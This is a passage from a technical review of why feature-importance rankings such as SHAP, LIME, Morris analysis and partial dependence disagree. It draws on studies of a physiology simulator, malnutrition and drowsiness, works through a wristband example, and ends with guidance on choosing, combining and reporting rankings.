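There are 48 separate rankings, one for each of the six outputs in each of the eight settings. The agreement between them is far above chance, but *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* calls it "partly mechanical". The researchers had too few clean runs to train a forest for each setting, so they split the SHAP values from the shared forest by setting and ranked the inputs again. The resulting rankings hardly varied. For three of the six outputs, SHAP gave the same top three inputs in all eight settings. Counting each output separately, SHAP produced nine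 different top threes, while Morris analysis produced 25.

When one method gives almost the same answer everywhere, the overlap mostly measures how often the other method gives that answer too. The overlap can be high even if SHAP misses every real difference between the settings. The pooled comparison avoids this problem because it makes only one comparison per output.

The two methods also used the same runs, so SHAP couldn't independently confirm the Morris results. The forests were less accurate than they first appeared. For blood oxygen, the usual test on rows left out of individual trees gave an R² of 0.95, but neighbouring runs in a trajectory differ in only one input, so most test rows had a near-copy in the training data. Holding out whole trajectories instead lowered R² to 0.87. Overlapping windows can inflate accuracy in the same way.

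**Discarded runs hid the effect of oxygen.** An elementary effect needs two runs, and the researchers used it only if both had passed the checks, which left 454 of the 1,120 steps. In both healthy settings and for the female body with severe lung failure, no step in inhaled oxygen remained, so the method gave no score there to the input that turned out to matter most for blood oxygen.

The large Morris steps made this more likely. The four oxygen levels were 21%, 47%, 74% and 100%, and each oxygen step moved between 21% and 74% or between 47% and 100%, so every step included a run with at least 74% oxygen.

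Such runs often failed the checks when the lungs were healthy, at least partly because of normal physiology. A healthy person who breathes plenty of oxygen has fully saturated blood, but the software treated an output that stayed at its ceiling as a fault. It also rejected blood oxygen above 600 mmHg. When the researchers reran 44 healthy cases on pure oxygen for longer, 40 settled, at a median of 643 mmHg, compared with a theoretical value of about 663 mmHg.

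The researchers repeated the analysis with a looser rule that also accepted runs whose outputs had not settled:

| | Original rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs kept, of 1,280 | 663 | 1,134 |
| Usable steps, of 1,120 | 454 | 969 |
| Settings with no score for inhaled oxygen | 3 | 0 |

Inhaled oxygen now ranked first for both blood oxygen and oxygen saturation in all three of those settings. The SHAP comparison could not have revealed this gap because the forests were trained on the same 663 runs. Under the looser rule, however, the average of an output that is still changing depends on when the recording stops.

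In the 30 rankings that scored the same inputs under both rules, switching rules never changed the top input, but in 11 of them it changed which inputs were in the top three.

Missing runs also left some scores based on little data. Half of the top-three scores came from seven or fewer of the 20 possible steps, and nine came from only one step each. An input with only one usable step has a σ of zero because there is no other step to compare it with, so the zero does not suggest a steady effect as it normally would.

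The researchers also repeated one setting, the male body with mild lung failure, with a new random set of 20 trajectories. The top input stayed the same for all six outputs. The top three inputs stayed the same for four outputs, and their order also stayed the same for three of those. The calculation failed in seven runs, up from four.

The new seed also changed whether one input was flagged for possible nonlinearity. The researchers planned to investigate an input further if σ/μ* was at least 0.6. For the effect of inhaled oxygen on blood oxygen, σ/μ* fell from 0.67 to 0.55 with the new seed, so the input no longer qualified. Twenty trajectories seem enough to identify the strongest input in this setting, but not to rank the others.

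### Malnutrition and drowsiness

*Explainable AI for Malnutrition Risk Prediction from m-Health and Clinical Data* measured agreement directly. The study followed 42 residents of an Italian care home, using weekly records of diet and health. For 27 of them, a smart scale also provided body measurements such as fat mass. The researchers trained a random forest and two boosted-tree models (XGBoost and LightGBM) to predict which residents were at risk of malnutrition.

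They ranked the features by SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and impurity importance, which measures how much the trees' splits on a feature separate the two classes. The table shows how many of SHAP's top five features were also in each other method's top five. Each cell lists the counts for the random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, in that order.

| SHAP compared with | 14 features, with body measurements | 10 features, without them |
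|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Impurity importance | 3, 5, 3 | 4, 3, 4 |
| LIME | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Random ranking, on average | 1.8 | 2.5 |

SHAP and LIME therefore shared only about 1.2 to 1.5 more features than two random rankings would. They ranked the same feature first for two of the six models, while SHAP and permutation importance did so for all six.

The body measurements also show how one signal can produce several related features. Body mass index had a correlation of 0.81 with fat mass index, which had a correlation of −0.91 with the percentage of body water. Several of these features ranked near the top for the random forest, while for the boosted models it was mostly body mass index alone. The researchers attribute this difference to how the models are trained. A random forest builds its trees independently, so different trees can rely on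 different measurements. In a boosted model, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so once the model uses body mass index, related measurements add less.

Differences between residents may also have influenced the rankings. Of the 42 residents, 29 had the same risk status in every recorded week. A model can predict well for such people by identifying them from features that rarely change, such as sex or a cognitive test score. Without body measurements, the cognitive score usually ranked first, and sex and age were often in the top five.

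The accuracy figures are consistent with this concern. With body measurements, the median accuracy was 93% to 95% for most kinds of model when a random split put weeks from the same person in both the training and test data. When the researchers tested each model on a resident whose data was not used to train it, the best medians were 75% to 80%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the test included only 21 residents.

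Hasan and colleagues handled this problem more carefully in their drowsiness study. They analysed data from 26 young adults who performed a 30-minute reaction-time task and rated their own sleepiness every five minutes. The researchers compared six ways of testing the models and preferred leaving out one participant at a time. With that method, a random forest was 80.1% accurate and detected 70.3% of the drowsy cases.

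One drowsiness study used SHAP and partial dependence to interpret its models. Its abstract reports that the analysis identified the most important physiological features and a clear cut-off between alert and drowsy, but it gives no measure of agreement between the two methods. Showing a SHAP ranking next to partial dependence curves can help a reader understand a model, but it does not test whether the methods would rank the features alike.

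### When a ranking makes physiological sense

Researchers often support a ranking by noting that it makes medical or physical sense. The malnutrition researchers checked this by comparing the trends from SHAP and LIME with the medical literature and a specialist's views. In the random forest, for example, predicted risk was highest for a body mass index below 20, close to the clinical underweight threshold of 18.5.

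This check can expose serious errors. If the model had predicted more risk for heavier residents, the researchers would have had good reason to look for a mistake in the data or code.

But passing the check is weaker evidence because experts can often explain more than one result. The model associated a higher percentage of body water with a higher risk of malnutrition. The researchers point out that older people often become dehydrated, partly because they eat too little fruit and vegetables, which might suggest the opposite. They explain the trend by the fact that malnourished people can retain fluid. This may be right, but the percentage of body water also falls as fat rises, so the model may have used it as another sign of thinness.

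Other trends were harder to explain. Predicted risk fell between the ages of 86 and 90, which the researchers attribute to a group of healthy residents of that age. Residents with more than four chronic diseases also had a lower predicted risk than those with fewer. The study had data on only two to seven diseases per person and counted every disease equally, so the lower risk is probably due more to the sample than to any protective effect of having more diseases.

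As with the tornado rankings, plausibility can't settle a disagreement between methods. For the XGBoost model without body measurements, SHAP ranked the cognitive score first and LIME ranked sex first. Both features are known to be associated with malnutrition. In this care home, almost all the records of people at risk came from women, so the high rank of sex may describe the model accurately but provide little information about men.

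A plausible ranking isn't necessarily evidence about causes. Hriez suggests that a large increase in server load might make the most recent residual more informative, but adds that the importance scores don't establish this cause. The Pulse researchers could change the simulator's inputs directly, so their Morris results do show what causes changes in the simulator. They caution, however, that their study doesn't validate Pulse against real patients.

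A model with a sensible feature ranking may also fail for new people. Without body measurements as inputs, the random forest and both boosted models had rankings and trends that the researchers considered clinically sound. In tests on residents left out of training, each of these kinds of model was wrong about four of the 30 residents in every week of their records.

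## What to do when the rankings disagree

Two rankings can differ because one analyst loaded an older model file, or because the model contains an interaction that the two methods treat differently. Only the second reason reveals anything about the model. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking three things before reporting a real disagreement: whether both methods explain the same output and features, whether they fill in absent features the same way, and how large each method's sampling error is. A longer, six-step version of these checks also suits Morris analysis and partial dependence.

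1. **Confirm that both methods explain the same thing.** This means the same model file, output scale and features. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but one of 0.99 only to 0.996, so the choice of scale changes which rows count most. Comparing two kinds of model is no substitute. Thackshanaramana proves that if the true relation contains an interaction, more training data will not remove the differences between their explanations.
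2. **Measure each method's noise.** The analyst reruns each method with new seeds and, for SHAP, new background samples. A gap smaller than the noise needs no other explanation.
3. **Match the data and ranges.** SHAP's background, the Morris ranges and the partial dependence grid should all come from the same rows. Otherwise the methods describe the model in different places.
4. **Test for interactions.** The analyst compares each partial dependence curve with its individual (ICE) curves. If the ICE curves are parallel, interactions can't explain the gap.
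5. **Test for correlation.** Correlated features can make a ranking depend on impossible rows or on the luck of one training run. The analyst redraws values only from similar rows, then retrains the model a few times.
6. **Interpret what remains.** The methods may still differ because one measures steepness and another measures shares of the prediction, or because one gives more weight to rare, large effects.

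Sarpong and Commey go further, writing that disagreement under different settings "reflects the choices, not the model". This seems too strict. If an analyst deliberately changes only one setting, the change in the ranking can be informative, as in the earlier example where SHAP's background was switched from all wearers to one wearer.

### The six steps on a wearable sensor

Suppose a wristband computes

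stress score = 50 + 6h + 3m + 8s(1 − t)

where h is heart rate, m movement, s skin conductance and t skin temperature. Each is rescaled so that its recorded values run evenly from −1 to 1. Conductance counts most when the skin is cool, since a hot wearer sweats anyway. The analyst can't see the formula, and has a SHAP ranking and a Morris ranking that seem unrelated:

| Feature | SHAP | Morris, 10 trajectories | Morris, many trajectories | Morris, recorded ranges |
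|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 4.0 | 11.7 | 16 | 16 |
| Heart rate | 3.0 | 42 | 42 | 12 |
| Movement | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skin temperature | 1.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Spearman correlation with SHAP | | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both methods used the same model file, score and features, so step 1 changes nothing. In step 2, running several hundred trajectories moves conductance back above temperature. About 8% of ten-trajectory analyses would rank those two features in the wrong order. In step 3, the analyst notices that the Morris range for heart rate was 40 to 180 beats per minute, although the recordings cover only 60 to 100. Using the recorded range cuts heart rate's μ* from 42 to 12.

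SHAP and Morris still rank movement and temperature in opposite orders. In step 4, the analyst finds that temperature has a flat partial dependence curve, but its ICE curves slope up for some rows and down for others. SHAP credits temperature with only half of its interaction with conductance. The analyst can count the interaction in full by measuring how far each prediction lies from the average of that row's ICE curve. The mean distance is 2.0 for temperature and 1.5 for movement, so temperature ranks higher, as it does in Morris.

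Heart rate and movement are correlated at 0.8 in the recordings. In step 5, the analyst retrains the model five times and gets nearly the same accuracy each time, but movement's weight varies from 1.4 to 3.4, and heart rate's weight changes to compensate. Movement's SHAP score therefore ranges from 0.7 to 1.7, which puts it below temperature's 1.0 in some models and above it in others. Conductance and heart rate stay first and second under both methods in all five models.

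The analyst can now report those two places with confidence. The analyst should also report that temperature changes the effect of conductance in the model, because the order of the other two depends on how much credit temperature should get for that change.

### GRANITE: finding regions where explanations agree

Herbinger and colleagues automate much of steps 4 and 5. Their GRANITE algorithm divides the data into regions where two chosen explanations agree:

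1. The analyst picks two explanations that differ in one respect. ICE and partial dependence differ in how they treat interactions, while ordinary and conditional permutation importance differ in how they treat correlation.
2. For each feature, the software pairs every row with every other row, takes that feature's value from one and the remaining values from the other, and runs the model. With 1,000 rows, this takes a million predictions per feature.
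3. It tries up to 40 split points on every feature, recomputes both explanations on each side, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement.
4. It repeats this inside each region until it reaches a depth limit or a region would have fewer than 20 rows. It then undoes splits that helped too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals. For a boosted-tree model, the table shows how much of the original disagreement remained:

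| Explanations compared | 1 level of splits | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The regions were easy to interpret. Splitting on whether it was a working day separated a pattern with rush-hour peaks from one with an afternoon peak.

A regional ranking makes sense only alongside the splits that define the regions. Over the whole dataset, ordinary permutation importance ranked "working day" second, while the conditional version gave it no importance because the weekday and holiday columns already determine it. Inside GRANITE's regions, both methods gave it no importance, but the feature still mattered because GRANITE had split on it.

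GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. If they change gradually, it may need many regions. For a simulated robot arm, it produced eight regions with eight curves each. Some of the drop in disagreement is also automatic, because features vary less within a smaller region. In the wristband example, one split at the middle temperature would cut the squared disagreement between ICE and partial dependence to a quarter, although the effect of conductance would still weaken steadily with temperature on each side of the split.

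### Choosing a method for the question

Often the disagreement matters less once the analyst decides what the ranking is for.

| Question | Suitable method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this patient get this score? | SHAP, with comparable patients as the background | To learn what would change the score, query the model directly |
| Which simulator inputs can we ignore? | Morris analysis | Set realistic ranges and report ties |
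| How does the output change as one input rises? | Partial dependence with ICE curves | Use accumulated local effects if features are strongly correlated |
| Which sensor can we remove? | Retraining without it | Also test removing correlated sensors together |

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance is a more direct way to answer the last question than any of the four methods. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) defines it as the change in predictive performance when a feature is excluded from training. The four methods describe a model that has all its sensors, but the next product will use a model trained without one, and that model can learn to rely on the others.

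Suppose the wristband's formula is also the correct formula for stress, and each retrained model makes the best use of the sensors it has left. Heart rate and movement are linearly related. The squared error then rises by these amounts:

| Removed | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 28.4 |
| Skin temperature | 7.1 |
| Heart rate | 4.3 |
| Movement | 1.1 |
| Heart rate and movement | 24.6 |

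SHAP and Morris analysis both ranked heart rate above temperature, but removing heart rate reduces the model's performance less than removing temperature does, because movement provides some of the same information as heart rate. Removing both heart rate and movement reduces performance far more than the separate results suggest. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) therefore recommends removing pairs of features together and retraining.

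The same paper used bike-rental data to compare ordinary permutation importance with a version that retrains the model after shuffling a feature. Temperature looked important under the ordinary measure but quite unimportant when the model was retrained. An analyst who used the ordinary measure to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly harming later analysis.

Retraining takes more computation than shuffling, but *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values take much more still and "have little to offer beyond LOCO". That conclusion is about a feature's importance in the process that generated the data, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants to know how an existing model reached a score. LOCO results are also noisy, so the analyst should repeat the training and test on people whose data was not used in it.

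### Why a deletion test may not settle the matter

One way to choose between explanations is a deletion test, which removes features in the order an explanation ranks them and records how the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful to the model, removing its top features should change the output quickly. However, the software has to replace the removed values with other values, and the choice of replacement can determine which explanation scores best.

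Suppose a score rises by 5 points per standard deviation of heart rate and by 2 per standard deviation of skin conductance. For a wearer who is 0.1 standard deviations above average on heart rate and 2 above on conductance, SHAP ranks conductance first and a LIME slope ranks heart rate first. Both explanations are correct, but a test that changes the inputs can favour either one, depending on how it changes them. Replacing each value with its average lowers the score by 0.5 points for heart rate and 4 for conductance, which matches the SHAP ranking. Shifting each value by one standard deviation changes the score by 5 points for heart rate and 2 for conductance, which matches the LIME ranking.

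Covert and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a classifier of handwritten digits. They compared two versions of SHAP, one that replaced absent pixels with zeros and one that used a surrogate model trained to handle missing pixels. A higher score is better:

| How the test removed pixels | SHAP with zeros | SHAP with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced them with zeros | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Used the surrogate | 0.5 | 3.2 |

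Each version scored best when the test removed pixels the same way that version did. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found similar reversals among more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier. They also proved that, even for a linear model, the best method can change with the choice of replacement for the removed inputs.

Deletion can also create unrealistic inputs. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested how much this matters, using networks designed so that the important pixels were known. Deletion scores matched the known answer much less closely when the test created inputs unlike the training data. Retraining after each deletion avoids this problem, but it tests what a new model can learn without the features, not what the original model used. Analysts running a deletion test should use at least two kinds of replacement and report the result for each.

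### Should an analyst combine the rankings?

Combining rankings can reduce noise. *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo, 2021) tests this with four kinds of model trained on 45 artificial datasets with known feature importances. The paper combines scores from SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients in several ways, and reports 15% less error overall than with single methods. The most accurate approach on average was a majority vote, which finds each feature's most common rank and averages the scores from the methods that gave it that rank.

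The data favoured combining the methods because each outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the methods were largely measuring the same thing. Even so, the majority vote's error was about 40% higher than SHAP's when only a fifth of the features affected the outcome. When all of them did, its error was 23% lower than that of the best single method. Rengasamy and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods can dilute a good one, and they recommend investigating the cause when there is no consensus.

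If the methods measure different things, the average rank may not measure any of them. In the wristband example, skin temperature ranks fourth by partial dependence and SHAP, third by Morris analysis and second by retraining. Movement ranks third by partial dependence and SHAP, and fourth by Morris analysis and retraining. Both have a median rank of 3.5, but this doesn't mean the two sensors are equally safe to remove. Reporting the spread next to the median at least shows that temperature's rank varies from second to fourth.

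Methods with a shared flaw shouldn't count as independent votes. Borgonovo and colleagues argue that errors from unrealistic inputs affect all the non-trivial importance measures, so several methods may agree because they make the same mistake. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), two gradient-based methods that used the same network and rule for choosing a reference input had correlations above 0.91 on all three datasets. LIME and SHAP, also applied to a single network, had a correlation of −0.137 on one of those datasets. The two gradient-based methods would usually outvote LIME, largely because of the settings they share.

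Giving more weight to methods that agree can make this worse. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) weights each method by how closely it matches the others, then tests the combined scores as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor. For explanations of single predictions, the weighting matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of eight datasets, but for global rankings it gave no significant improvement.

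Averaging repeated runs of one method is safer, as is averaging SHAP rankings from several retrained models if the question is about the training procedure. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) favours combining the models before measuring importance, because errors in LOCO and a related Shapley measure depend on how far the models fall short of the best possible predictions. The resulting ranking describes the combined model.

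### What to report with a ranking

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use local attributions. It doesn't cover Morris analysis or partial dependence, but most items extend to them easily:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Model version, training data, and whether the output is a score, probability or log-odds |
| Features | Units, groups, and any rounding, rescaling or absolute values |
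| Reference data | Background rows for SHAP; input ranges for Morris analysis; grid and rows for partial dependence |
| Meaning of "absent" or "local" | Marginal or conditional SHAP; LIME's binning and kernel width |
| Sampling design | Type of SHAP estimator; Morris levels and step size |
| Mathematical properties | For example, whether the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average |
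| Computation and noise | Numbers of coalitions, perturbed rows or trajectories; seeds; variation between runs |
| Sanity check | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, with its settings |
| Known problems | Correlated features, unrealistic rows and discarded runs |

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard. Completing it can take just one paragraph, as Sarpong and Commey show for an invented credit model. Their paragraph includes the number of reference rows (1,000) and the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio (0.71).

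For a global ranking, the report should also state the rule for converting attributions or curves into one score per feature, and the number of cases used. It should include the raw scores as well as the ranks, so that another team can tell a near-tie from a clear lead.
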